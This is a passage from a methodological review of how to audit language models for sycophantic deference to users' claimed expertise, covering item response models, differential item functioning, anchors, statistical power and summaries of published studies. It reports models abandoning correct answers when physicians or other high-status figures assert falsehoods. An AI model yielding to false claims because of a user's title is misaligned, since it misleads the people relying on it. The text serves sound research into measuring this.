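The area between the two curves measures the size of the difference. When the curves have the same discrimination, the area equals the change in resistance, which is 0.6 in the example. When the curves cross, the gaps on either side of the crossing can cancel, so researchers also calculate the area without regard to sign. Both areas depend on the range of θ included, and a wide gap at values of θ that no real model has would be of little practical interest.

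### Why the replies cannot fix the scale

All these comparisons need both groups on a common scale, and the replies alone cannot provide one. Suppose a researcher adds a constant c to the trait of every examinee in the physician group, and to the resistance of every claim in that group. Then

a[(θ + c) − (b + c)] = a(θ − b)

Adding the same constant to θ and b for one group of users leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the constant cancels. More data would not help, because the two versions fit any set of replies equally well. For example, a tendency to yield that is 0.8 higher with physicians, with the claims unchanged, gives the same predictions as an unchanged tendency with every claim 0.8 less resistant. If discrimination can also differ between groups, multiplying θ and b by any positive number and dividing a by it leaves the predictions unchanged too.

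Testers usually resolve this by assuming that certain items, called anchors, work the same way for both groups. A wrong anchor shifts the results for every other item. The table adapts an example from Wallin and Huang's review, *Differential Item Functioning*. Every claim in the example has a discrimination of 1, and the figure for each claim is the extra log-odds of yielding to physicians at the same θ.

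| | Claims 1, 2 and 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 | Trait difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Claim 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both rows predict the same replies. In the second, the three unaffected claims seem to favour laypeople, and the most affected claim looks normal. The differences between claims are the same in both rows; for example, claim 5 is 0.2 above claim 4 in each. We can therefore tell from the replies that two claims behave differently, but not which one is unusual.

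### Choosing and purifying anchors

When testers do not know which items are safe anchors, they often search for them in steps, a process called purification:

1. Choose provisional anchors, for example every claim except the one under test.
2. Require the anchors to have the same parameters in both groups, which fixes the scale.
3. Test each claim on that scale.
4. Remove any flagged claims from the anchors, and repeat until the set stops changing.

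A longer list of anchors makes the scale more precise but is more likely to include a claim that differs between groups. Such claims may remain even after the list stops changing. Chen and colleagues warn that when several items differ between groups, they can hide one another or make sound items appear to differ. The final p-values also don't account for uncertainty in the choice of anchors, so the false alarm rate may be higher than stated.

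When Zhang and colleagues tried purification across their ten languages, no anchors remained, so they used the 40 prompts with the smallest differences on Lord's test. In simulations where half of the prompts had built-in differences, split evenly between the two directions, only 4% of the anchors chosen this way were faulty. When all the differences went in the same direction, 60% were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. A physician's title would probably shift most claims in the same direction, so anchor selection is likely to fail when a model has a general preference for physicians.

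### Holding the trait fixed

In a deference experiment, the same model replies under both cues, so the researcher can use a single θ for both. A general preference for physicians then cannot be absorbed into a separate θ for the physician group, and the researcher can measure the title's effect on each claim without anchors. Because only the title changed, a temporary rise in the model's tendency to yield would be the same effect described differently.

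The same reasoning applies to personas only if each one appears under both cues. Otherwise, a hundred invented physicians may be more persuasive than a hundred invented laypeople because of their age or manner, and the researcher can't separate that effect from the effect of the job. The researcher can avoid this by writing each biography twice, changing only the job, and giving both versions the same θ.

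### One model for the overall difference and the exceptions

With θ fixed, a single equation can describe both a general preference and its exceptions:

log-odds of yielding = a(θ − b) + δ(cue) + d(item, cue)

Here δ is the overall difference between a cue and the reference cue, and d is a claim's departure from that difference. Both are zero for the reference cue, in this case the layperson. The researcher also requires the departures to average zero across claims, because otherwise adding a constant to δ and subtracting it from every d would leave the model's predictions unchanged. This constraint affects only how the cue's effect is divided between δ and d. Their sum, the total effect on a claim, comes directly from comparing replies to the two users.

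In an invented example with two claims, the model's θ is −1.

| | "Antibiotics cure influenza" | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (a) | 1 | 2 |
| Resistance (b) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds with laypeople | −2 | −3 |
| Yield rate with laypeople | 12% | 4.7% |
| Overall difference (δ) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Departure (d) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Log-odds with physicians | −0.6 | −2.8 |
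| Yield rate with physicians | 35% | 5.7% |
| Odds ratio | 4.1 | 1.2 |

The overall odds ratio of 2.2 describes neither claim well, because the physician title has a large effect on the medical claim and almost none on the one about Australia. Another model with a θ of 0 would have the same odds ratio for each claim, but it would yield to laypeople 27% of the time on both claims, and to physicians 60% of the time on the medical claim and 31% on the one about Australia.

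Gilbert and colleagues fitted a model with the same structure to antidepressant trials, but set every discrimination to 1. Among studies of language models, the closest is by Zhang and colleagues. Their equation has terms for the model, the prompt, the language, and the combination of prompt and language. The last term corresponds to d. They tested how well the equation separated safe from unsafe responses that it had not been fitted to, and it scored 0.940 with that term and 0.888 without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

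The largest departures in their data also revealed faulty prompts, including one that mistranslated "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car". A researcher who finds a large d in a deference experiment should likewise reread the claim before drawing conclusions about the title, since the claim might, for example, make little sense coming from a layperson.

Zhang and colleagues also let the effect of language vary from model to model. A deference study needs a similar term because a cue such as a title may affect some models more than others. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) reports simulations in which an item response model that assumed the same treatment effect for everyone gave badly biased estimates of the average effect when the effect varied between people. The researcher can check the result against a simpler estimate, the average of the differences in log-odds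 for each model and claim.

### What the medical experiment's model leaves out

Ping and colleagues estimated the effects of users' roles with a close relative of this equation:

log-odds of yielding = constant + role + evidence + grounding + question + model

"Grounding" indicates whether the system prompt contained the verified answer. The terms for question and model are random intercepts, so each question and each model has its own deviation from the average. The analysis assumes that these deviations are normally distributed. The model's deviation corresponds to θ, the question's deviation is its resistance with the sign reversed, and the role effect corresponds to δ. Every question has a discrimination of 1. The equation has no d, so it assumes that a physician's title multiplies the odds of yielding by 2.62 on each of the 500 questions.

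Adding d would show how much the title's effect varies across questions. Suppose the effect had the same average as before and a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds (an invented figure). The odds ratio would then lie between 0.55 and 12.6 on about 95% of questions. On roughly one question in nine, the title would make the models less likely to yield.

It would also make the average appear less certain. The published 95% interval for the physician's odds ratio runs from 2.53 to 2.73. If the effect varied that much, an interval that generalised to other medical questions would run from about 2.42 to 2.84. Variation between models would matter more because there were only five. If the effect had a standard deviation of 0.5 across models, the interval would run from about 1.7 to 4.1.

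The experiment has enough data to estimate this variation, but not to measure each question's effect precisely. Each question had at most 300 follow-up trials per role. If the models yielded in 15 of 300 trials with laypeople and 27 of 300 with physicians, the odds ratio would be 1.88. Even if the trials were independent, its 95% interval would run from 0.98 to 3.6. A mixed model reduces the risk of reading too much into such results by shrinking each question's estimate towards the average, most strongly for questions with few yields.

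Researchers can also test whether a feature of the questions explains the variation. Ping and colleagues sorted their questions into five categories, such as treatment and diagnosis, so they could add a term for each combination of role and category. Gilbert and colleagues did the same with their subscale of depression symptoms.

Leaving out d can create a false difference between models. Suppose a physician's title has its largest effect on claims that models accept easily. A resistant model yields almost only on those claims, so its overall yielding would rise sharply with the title. It would seem more sensitive to the title than other models, even if the title had the same effect on every model for any given claim. Gilbert and colleagues found this kind of error in simulations, and letting the effect vary between items removed it.

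### When there are no known anchors

Records of real conversations rarely allow such pairing. Real physicians differ from laypeople in more than their titles, so their θ may differ too. The researcher therefore needs another way to fix the scale.

Chen and colleagues choose the scale that minimises the sum of the absolute DIF effects. They first treat an arbitrary item as the anchor, then find the shift that minimises this sum. When every discrimination is 1, this sets the median effect to zero. In the five-claim example the median is 0, so the method recovers the true effects. It is certain to find the right scale if more than half of the items are free of DIF. If the highest discrimination is twice the lowest, more than two-thirds must be free of DIF for this guarantee to hold. Unlike purification, the method also gives valid p-values.

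A general preference for physicians would break the method's main assumption. If a physician's title added 0.8 to the log-odds of yielding on eight claims out of ten, the method would treat 0.8 as a difference in the trait and flag the two unaffected claims. Assuming instead that the claim-specific effects average zero would give a trait difference of 0.64, with effects of 0.16 on each of the eight claims and −0.64 on each of the other two. *Differential Item Functioning* notes that the responses alone cannot justify either rule.

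Robust scaling, which Peter Halpin proposed in 2024, treats items with DIF as outliers and estimates the scale from the rest. *aiDIF*, a software package, applies this method to essays that both people and an AI system have scored. For each item, the package compares the gap between groups under human scoring with the gap under AI scoring. If an item has the same large gap under both, the AI has reproduced the human scorers' pattern.

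A deference study could use this method to compare a judge that sees the user cue with one that does not. If the gap between physicians and laypeople on a claim were 0.9 when the judge could not see the cue and 0.5 when it could, showing the judge the cue would have hidden 0.4 of the gap. Because both judges score the same replies, their errors tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel when one gap is subtracted from the other. If each gap had a standard error of 0.2 and the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the change would be 0.18. Treating the errors as uncorrelated would give 0.28, which is too large.

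This method would miss a judge that is equally lenient towards physicians on every claim. When the package aligns the scales itself, it assumes that most items are unaffected by which judge scores them, so it would treat the leniency as a difference between the scales and correct for it. Counting how often the two judges disagree about the same reply avoids this problem because it doesn't need a common scale.

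### When yielding is more than one trait

All these models represent an examinee's tendency to yield as a single number. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes instead that sycophancy combines several more basic traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* had already found that a single trait could not account for language models' refusals on a safety benchmark.

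If yielding involves two traits, matching personas on one number can create false DIF. Suppose a test has five medical claims and five everyday ones. The physician personas have a persuasiveness of 1 on medical claims and 0 on everyday claims, while the lay personas have 0.5 on both. Each group averages 0.5, so a one-trait model would treat them as equally persuasive. The medical claims would appear to favour physicians by 0.5, and the everyday claims would appear to favour laypeople by 0.5. An analysis with enough data would flag all ten claims, even though each works the same way for any two personas who are equally persuasive on its subject.

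Giving the same model both cues prevents this error because it doesn't require matching different examinees. But δ would still average over different kinds of deference, so its value would depend on how many medical claims the researcher included. A separate δ for each subject area would be more informative.

Models may also differ in which claims they accept. One might resist medical claims but accept historical ones, while another does the reverse. If the equation ignores this, the odds ratio for the user's title shrinks towards 1, much as it does when a researcher pools strata with different baselines. The researcher can add a term for each pairing of model and claim. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* uses fewer parameters by placing models and items on a map and adjusting the log-odds according to the distance between them.

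## How far the flags can be trusted

A flag may show that a user's title matters, but it can also result from chance, a poor choice of matching variable or a coding mistake. The published DIF studies of language models contain likely examples of all three, although they compare one developer with another, one language with another, or chatbots with students, rather than different kinds of users.

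### Developers, languages and students

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 harmful requests. The researchers sorted the models into three bands by their estimated tendency to refuse, then ran a Mantel-Haenszel test on each request. With a separate 5% cut-off for each request, the tests flagged 94 requests as differing between the developers, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

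To allow for the number of tests, they simulated 5,000 sets of answers without any DIF and recorded the largest difference in each set. They chose a cut-off that this difference exceeded in only 5% of the sets. The differences for thirteen requests exceeded the cut-off. In the comparison of closed and open models, the same step reduced the number of flags from 41 to none.

Only one of the 13 flags remained after the narrower matching by type of request. Flags that disappear this way in a deference test could still reflect a real difference. If a physician's title made a model yield more on every medical claim and on no others, matching on total yields across all subjects would flag the medical claims, but matching on medical yields alone would not.

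Even the stricter cut-off may have been too lenient. The simulations treated models as independent once their tendency to refuse was accounted for, but models from one developer share training methods. The researchers warn that this may have inflated the number of differences found between developers.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* flagged far more items. It tested about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on translated mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages.

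| Compared with English | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged, on average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average shift in difficulty, in log-odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |

The general-knowledge questions shifted more on average but had fewer flags, so the number of flags is a poor measure of how much DIF a test contains. Across both benchmarks, the shifts changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points on average, and by 38 points for flagged items. Translation rewrites the whole question, while a user cue adds a phrase, so there is no reason to expect a deference test to flag a third or half of its claims.

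Zeinfeld and colleagues applied two methods to the same 62 exam questions. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 46 of them as differing between students and chatbots, and logistic regression flagged 20. The two methods also disagreed about which group some questions favoured. The researchers concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel test was noisy and recommended logistic regression.

The paper's tables suggest a simpler explanation for the disagreement about direction, which is that a sign was swapped in one of the analyses. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged all 20 of the questions that logistic regression did, but in the opposite direction every time, and noise would not reverse every result. On one chemistry question, for example, 92% of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with 43% of the students', although the groups had similar scores overall. Logistic regression showed an advantage for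 the chatbots on that question, while the Mantel-Haenszel test showed a disadvantage.

The researchers also ran a placebo test, replacing the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times so that any flag had to be false. By the counts they report, the Mantel-Haenszel test gave 95 false flags in 3,100 tests, or about 3%, which is normal for a test with a 5% error rate and a minimum effect size. Logistic regression gave none on the entrance exam but at least 31 on the chemistry test, to the Mantel-Haenszel test's 28. This is weak evidence for preferring either method.

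The placebo test also could not detect a more serious problem. The human students were separate people, but the 120 "artificial students" in the chatbot group were six chatbots that each took the test 20 times.

### Repeated answers and related models

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows why repeated answers from one model are not like answers from separate people. In the study, 15 models estimated quantities. When a model answered the same question twice, the two answers varied independently around its average answer to that question. But across questions, the errors in two such answers had a correlation of 0.91, because the model tended to make the same mistake each time. Twenty runs therefore precisely measure how one model handles one question, but provide almost no information about how it handles another.

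Having the same model rate an item again soon adds almost no information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. If repeated ratings have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them carries no more information than two independent ratings.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports on a sycophancy audit that collected 8,830 replies from Gemini models to 350 prompts. Replies to the same prompt had a correlation of only 0.17, but with about 25 replies per prompt, the whole set carried only as much information as about 1,716 independent replies. The published confidence intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow. The main differences between generations of Gemini were large enough to remain after correcting for this, but a small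 difference between two users might not be.

Different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error* could not confirm that related models were more alike, but the average correlation between two different models' errors was 0.59. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judge models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent judges.

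These studies measured errors, and models may respond to a user's title in ways that are more similar than their errors, or less. Still, an auditor who finds the same preference in ten models should not count it as ten separate confirmations.

### How many claims and how many repetitions

Suppose a model yields to laypeople in 5% of trials and to physicians in 9%. The odds ratio is 1.88, just below the cut-off that test makers call large. An experiment has 80% power if it would detect this gap four times out of five. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent trials needed per cue is roughly

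(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two yield rates. The result is about 635, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 640.

Those trials are independent only if each uses a different claim. If a researcher repeats a few claims many times, the result depends on which claims were chosen. Giving both users the same claims removes part of this problem, because a persuasive claim raises both yield rates. That part can be large. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that process images, differences between items accounted for about 45% of the variation on the log-odds scale.

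Pairing does not remove differences in the cue's effect from one claim to another. In an invented example, the physician's title raises the yield rate from 5% to 21% on a quarter of claims and has no effect on the rest, so the average gap is still four points.

| Claims | Repetitions per cue | Trials per cue | Standard error of the gap | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 1 | 640 | 1.4 points | 80% |
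| 32 | 20 | 640 | 1.9 points | 58% |
| 32 | 200 | 6,400 | 1.3 points | 87% |
| 320 | 20 | 6,400 | 0.6 points | Over 99% |

With 32 claims, no number of repetitions can bring the standard error below 1.2 points, because another set of 32 might contain more or fewer of the affected claims. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) proves that in evaluations by judge models, more repetitions reduce only the noise in individual replies, while more items reduce the variance due to differences between items.

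Some repetition is still worthwhile. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated that two models' scores on a 164-question coding test must differ by 11 percentage points to be significant, given one answer per question and no pairing. Either pairing the answers by question or averaging repeated answers reduces this threshold to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. In paired comparisons, Wang usually found more noise in the repeated answers than in the choice of questions. Repetition alone is enough if the auditor cares only about a fixed list of claims, such as the dosing errors a hospital most wants to prevent.

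The same reasoning applies to wordings and judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (2026) separates the variation due to items, prompt wordings and repetitions. Each kind shrinks only when the researcher samples more of its source. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that more items also do not help if a judge model consistently favours one of the systems it scores. Only more judges reduce that error, but judges tend to make the same errors, so hiding the user cue from them is probably the better protection.

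The confidence interval has to reflect the number of claims as well as the number of replies. Resampling by claim is a simple way to do this. The researcher draws claims at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set, and keeps all the replies to each drawn claim, under both cues, together. The researcher then recalculates the gap and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual replies would make the interval too narrow, as would treating the 640 trials in the second row of the table as independent.

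### Testing many claims at once

Finding the exceptional claims instead requires more trials on fewer claims, because each claim has to be tested separately. A researcher needs about 640 trials per cue on a single claim to distinguish 5% from 9%.

Testing 100 claims further increases the number of trials needed for each one. At the 5% level, about five claims would be flagged by chance even if the title had no effect on any of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each claim's p-value has to be below 0.0005. That takes about 1,520 trials per cue, or about 300,000 replies for all 100 claims. Detecting a larger jump, from 5% to 21%, takes only about 165 trials per cue, or 33,000 replies. Most audits are therefore likely to identify only the claims on which a title has a very large effect.

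The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which the cross-language study used, is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of flags that are false, rather than the chance of having any false flags. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.05/100. If the tenth-smallest is 0.004, it is below its limit of 0.005, so the researcher flags the ten claims with the smallest p-values. Bonferroni would flag only those below 0.0005. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first search whose flags the researcher will test again, but Bonferroni is better for a public statement about a particular claim.

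Either correction works only if it counts every test, not just the most striking ones that get reported. An audit with 100 claims, four user cues and five models can involve thousands of comparisons. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) grouped its tests by outcome, correcting 12 as one family and four others as another. Researchers should choose such groupings before seeing the results.

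A search for exceptions should test whether the title's effect on a claim differs from its average effect across claims, rather than from zero. The cut-off can come from simulations like those for the refusal benchmark, but with the title having the same effect on every claim.

### Repeating the test

The largest study of DIF between language models suggests that lists of flagged items are only partly repeatable. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) used thousands of models to compare families such as Llama and Qwen on five benchmarks. They split the models into two halves, keeping each uploader's models in the same half, and estimated DIF separately in each.

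They then took the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half. Between 32% and 39% of these were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The differences were therefore partly real, but most items in one top fifth were not in the other. Lists limited to statistically significant items might have overlapped more.

Real differences can also be hard to explain. Zheng and Yang compared 250 items that stood out in both halves with 250 similar items that did not. Two language models labelled the items' content without knowing which set each item came from, and none of ten yes-or-no features reliably separated the two sets. An auditor reading a list of flagged claims will probably see some pattern, but should trust it only if it predicts the results on new claims.

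A deference experiment needs to be repeated in two ways. Rerunning a flagged claim and trying new wordings of it tests whether the user's title really affects the model's response to that claim. The estimated effect will usually be smaller the second time, because chance helped some claims pass the cut-off the first time. Trying new claims tests whether the pattern extends further, for example whether the model defers to physicians on drug doses in general.

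### A procedure for an audit

1. Choose the model, the user cues and the smallest gap that would matter. Test the version that people actually use, because sycophancy can differ between access modes. Write down the main comparison and the planned corrections before collecting any data.
2. Write wrong and right claims about questions with settled answers, and have an expert check them. Set some claims aside for the final test.
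3. Record the model's answer to each bare question. In separate trials, measure how often it yields to each claim when the user gives no cue.
4. Run a pilot with about 30 claims. Use it to estimate the yield rates and how much the cue's effect varies between claims, then decide how many claims and repetitions to use.
5. Attach every cue to every claim, in several wordings and in separate conversations. Include a cue that should not matter, such as a hobby.
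6. Remove the cue before a judge scores the replies. Have people check a sample for each cue, and plant a known difference to see whether the analysis finds it.
7. Compare two batches of trials that use the same cue. A clear gap between them means that something is wrong with the experiment or the analysis. Check the sign of the result on made-up data too.
8. Calculate the gap between users on each claim and average the gaps. Give the result in percentage points and as an odds ratio, with an interval from resampling claims.
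9. Look for claims whose effects differ from the average. Correct for the number of tests, and ignore differences too small to matter.
10. Retest the flagged claims with fresh runs and new wordings. Test any apparent pattern on the claims set aside in step 2.
11. Publish the yield rates for every claim and cue, including the claims without flags and the right claims, so that others can repeat the analysis with a different matching variable.

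## Studies of claimed expertise and rank

No published experiment appears to follow this procedure from start to finish, but several vary the expertise of whoever makes a false claim. The effects range from almost none to a drop in one model's accuracy from 54% to 19%. In some experiments the expert is the user, and in others it is a third party mentioned in the prompt or another AI agent.

### Users who describe their own expertise

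*When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven small models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. The user always favoured a wrong option, which the researchers picked at random. In one condition the user wrote only "I believe the right answer is" and a letter. In three others the user first claimed a level of expertise in the subject, for example as a "rookie" in professional psychology (beginner), a "practitioner" in high-school biology (intermediate) or an "authority" in computational linguistics (advanced).

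When users gave an opinion without stating their expertise, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average. This hardly changed when users stated a level of expertise, with averages of 62.8% for beginners, 60.9% for intermediate users and 62.3% for advanced ones. The paper gives 4.4 percentage points as the largest difference within any one model, but its detailed results show 4.5 for Qwen and 7.2 for Pythia. Pythia was the only model that yielded more to advanced users than to beginners. The other six yielded to advanced users as much as to beginners or slightly less.

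Seo and colleagues also found that it made almost no difference whether users claimed expertise in the question's subject, expertise in another subject, or no relevant expertise.

Ping and colleagues found a much larger effect when they put false medical claims to five open-weight models in 1.2 million trials. The odds that a model would give up its earlier correct answer were 2.62 times as high for challenges by physicians as for challenges by laypeople, 2.19 times as high for medical students and 1.23 times as high for nurses. Most challenges from every group still failed. The table shows how often the models gave in.

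| Model | Layperson | Nurse | Medical student | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.33% | 0.40% | 0.41% | 0.50% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.87% | 2.41% | 2.40% | 5.08% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.35% | 5.59% | 13.08% | 8.53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.15% | 7.50% | 12.62% | 10.56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 9.78% | 13.21% | 12.69% | 20.81% |
| All five | 5.05% | 5.77% | 8.15% | 9.01% |

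The odds ratio for physicians is only 1.86 when calculated from the bottom row. The published figure of 2.62 comes from comparing roles on the same question and model, which avoids the shrinkage that pooling causes.

The effect varies considerably between models. The physician's odds ratio, calculated from each model's row, is 6.1 for Qwen3, 2.4 for DeepSeek, about 1.5 for both Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, and 1.2 for Mistral. If these five are a sample of language models in general, the 95% interval for the average effect runs from about 0.9 to 4.7, far wider than the published interval of 2.53 to 2.73. All five ratios are above 1, so other models probably also defer more to the physician's phrase, but how much more is hard to predict.

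The order of the roles also differs between models. Mistral and Qwen2.5 yielded most to medical students, and Mistral yielded less to nurses than to laypeople. Only GPT-OSS, which hardly ever yields, has the same order as the overall odds ratios. That order also does not match professional rank, because the "nurse" in the prompts is a nurse practitioner and the student has not yet qualified.

Whether a model yielded depended more on the question than on the role or the model. In follow-up challenges, the odds of yielding were 16 times as high for a question one standard deviation more susceptible than average, and 5.6 times as high for a model one standard deviation more susceptible. For claims in the first message, the figures were 67 and 3.2. Across both kinds of trial, models yielded 16.6% of the time on questions about epidemiology and risk factors, such as how many people have a disease,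 compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for the other four categories. Putting the verified answer in the system prompt lowered the 16.6% rate only to 13.7%.

Epidemiology accounts for 45 of the 500 questions but, by these rates, for roughly a third of the cases in which a model yields. The role effects therefore depend heavily on how models respond when a physician disputes a number. They may be a weaker guide to how models respond when a physician disputes a treatment, which matters more to a patient.

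*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how plainly models correct a professor and a novice. Its users mention a false statement while asking for something else, without arguing for it. The novice is studying for an exam and wants search terms or resources related to the statement, while the professor wants academic papers. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 537 false statements in each of five languages: English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. A judge model then marked the phrases in each reply that refuted, softened, praised or confirmed the statement.

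The models pushed back in some form in 65.3% of replies to these requests. When they did, they seem to have used an explicit refutation, such as "is false", more often with novices than with professors. The rest of the pushback was indirect, with phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". The models also pushed back less on statements that users attributed to a textbook than on those attributed to a friend.

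The professor's title may not explain the difference, because the two users ask for different things. Someone who wants papers about a doubtful claim might plan to criticise it, so a model has less reason to correct that person. Still, the study identifies a form of unequal treatment that yield rates would miss, since a model could hold to the right answer with every user yet leave some of them misinformed. In the study's test with 300 people, vague pushback sometimes failed to correct readers' beliefs.

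### Endorsements by third parties

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added one line to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". Each subject had four levels of endorser, and each endorser backed the right answer in one prompt and a wrong one in another. The table shows how accuracy changed for an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the clearest case among the eleven models. Without any endorsement, this model correctly answered 54.3% of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

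| Endorser | Wrong answer endorsed | Right answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 points | −12.7 points |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 points | +11.6 points |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 points | +38.1 points |

Most of the loss comes at the last step, from chief resident to physician, even though a chief resident is already a qualified doctor. The loss was 9.3 points when the chief resident endorsed a wrong answer and 35.6 points when the physician did. The model was also more confident after the physician's wrong endorsement than it was without one.

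A correct endorsement from the physician raised the model's accuracy about as much as an incorrect one lowered it. By these figures, the physician's endorsements would raise accuracy overall if more than about 48% of them were correct. The first-year student's endorsements lowered accuracy even when they were correct. The model may have treated a novice's support as evidence against an option, or the extra line may have distracted it.

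Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 25.7% on MedQA without an endorsement, about what guessing would give. Its accuracy rose by 22 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and fell by 17 when a physician did. This odd result probably comes from the baseline, because Mammen and colleagues took the model's answer from the probabilities of the option letters, and this model normally reasons in writing first. Comparing endorsers with each other avoids the problem. From the least expert endorser to the most expert, accuracy under wrong endorsements fell by 39 points for this model and by 34 for DeepSeek-R1.

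On mathematics, the results for Llama-3.1-8B are identical to three decimal places whether the endorser was an undergraduate, a graduate student or a professor, and whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. Either the model chose the same letters regardless of the endorsement, or the table contains a copying error. The gradient by rank is therefore less consistent across models than the paper suggests, though it is clear in several.

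The paper also concludes that reasoning models are as susceptible as others, but it could not test this because the models had no chance to write out their reasoning. A follow-up, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), again attributed wrong answers to medical questions to advisers of varying expertise, and found a graded response to expertise in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Having the models write out their reasoning only partly reversed the effect.

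The same pattern appears when the false claim is in a document. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) showed misleading sources to research agents, which search for material and write reports from it. On average across six combinations of agent software and model, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the source had high authority, 57.7% when it had medium and 46.2% when it had low. Format made a bigger difference than authority. Agents adopted 61.0% of false conclusions from texts that looked like academic papers and 37.5% of those from posts.

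### Credibility that depends on the claim

A source may be credible on one subject but not on another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) asked six models to rate the credibility of obscure, deliberately meaningless statements on a seven-point scale. Two used New Age language and two used physics vocabulary, and Guan attributed each to a scientist or to a spiritual leader. The models answered either as themselves or in the role of one of 301 participants from an earlier experiment with the New Age statements.

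Those people had rated the statements 0.64 points higher when they came from the scientist. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and answering method, the models did the opposite, rating the New Age statements higher when they came from the spiritual leader. The other two showed no clear difference. With the physics vocabulary, ten of the twelve combinations produced higher ratings for the scientist's statements.

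For Claude Haiku 4.5, answering as itself, the scientist's advantage was −1.02 points on the New Age statements and +0.97 on the physics statements. DeepSeek-V3's figures were −1.09 and +1.02. Each model's average across the two kinds of statement is close to zero, so anyone who saw only the overall difference would conclude that these models trust the two sources equally. Item-by-item methods can find this kind of reversal, but with only two statements of each kind, the experiment cannot show which feature of physics language causes it.

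Most of the change came from the spiritual leader's ratings, which fell by between 0.40 and 4.60 points when the wording changed to physics. The scientist's ratings never rose by more than 0.89 points. Guan suggests that the models penalise the leader for speaking outside the leader's field.

A second experiment replaced titles with track records. Two villagers forecast river levels for 20 weeks, and one was right 18 times and the other 10. Each then offered explanations for events in the village, such as a recurring fever. Five of the six models rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points more likely (on a 100-point scale) when it came from the better forecaster. For explanations involving spirits, the increase was at most 6 points. Four of the five models still showed this gap between natural and spiritual explanations when Guan had them answer as residents of a village where spirits exist.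 That raised the starting ratings for spiritual explanations from near zero to between 26 and 63, so low starting ratings alone probably don't explain the gap in those four models.

A deference experiment should therefore include claims from outside the expert's field as well as inside it.

### Rank among AI agents

Two experiments vary rank instead of knowledge. Both study AI agents interacting with each other, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model would treat a person who claims seniority.

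*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted a 1972 psychology experiment in which airmen judged ambiguous patterns with a partner they believed to be of a different rank. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. Each then saw the other's rating and could revise its own. A copy counted as deferring if its rating moved towards its partner's by more than 0.01.

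| Labels given to the two copies | First copy defers | Second copy defers |
|---|---|---|
| Senior expert and junior trainee | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Equal colleagues | 42.5% | 44.1% |

Compared with copies labeled as equal colleagues, the copy labeled junior deferred about 15 points more often and the copy labeled senior 18 points less often. But the prompts also stated whose judgment "takes precedence". In a pilot that described only credentials and expertise, the gap between the copies was 6 points, which chance could explain (p = 0.23). Much of the 35-point gap may therefore come simply from the model following instructions, as Barkett also argues.

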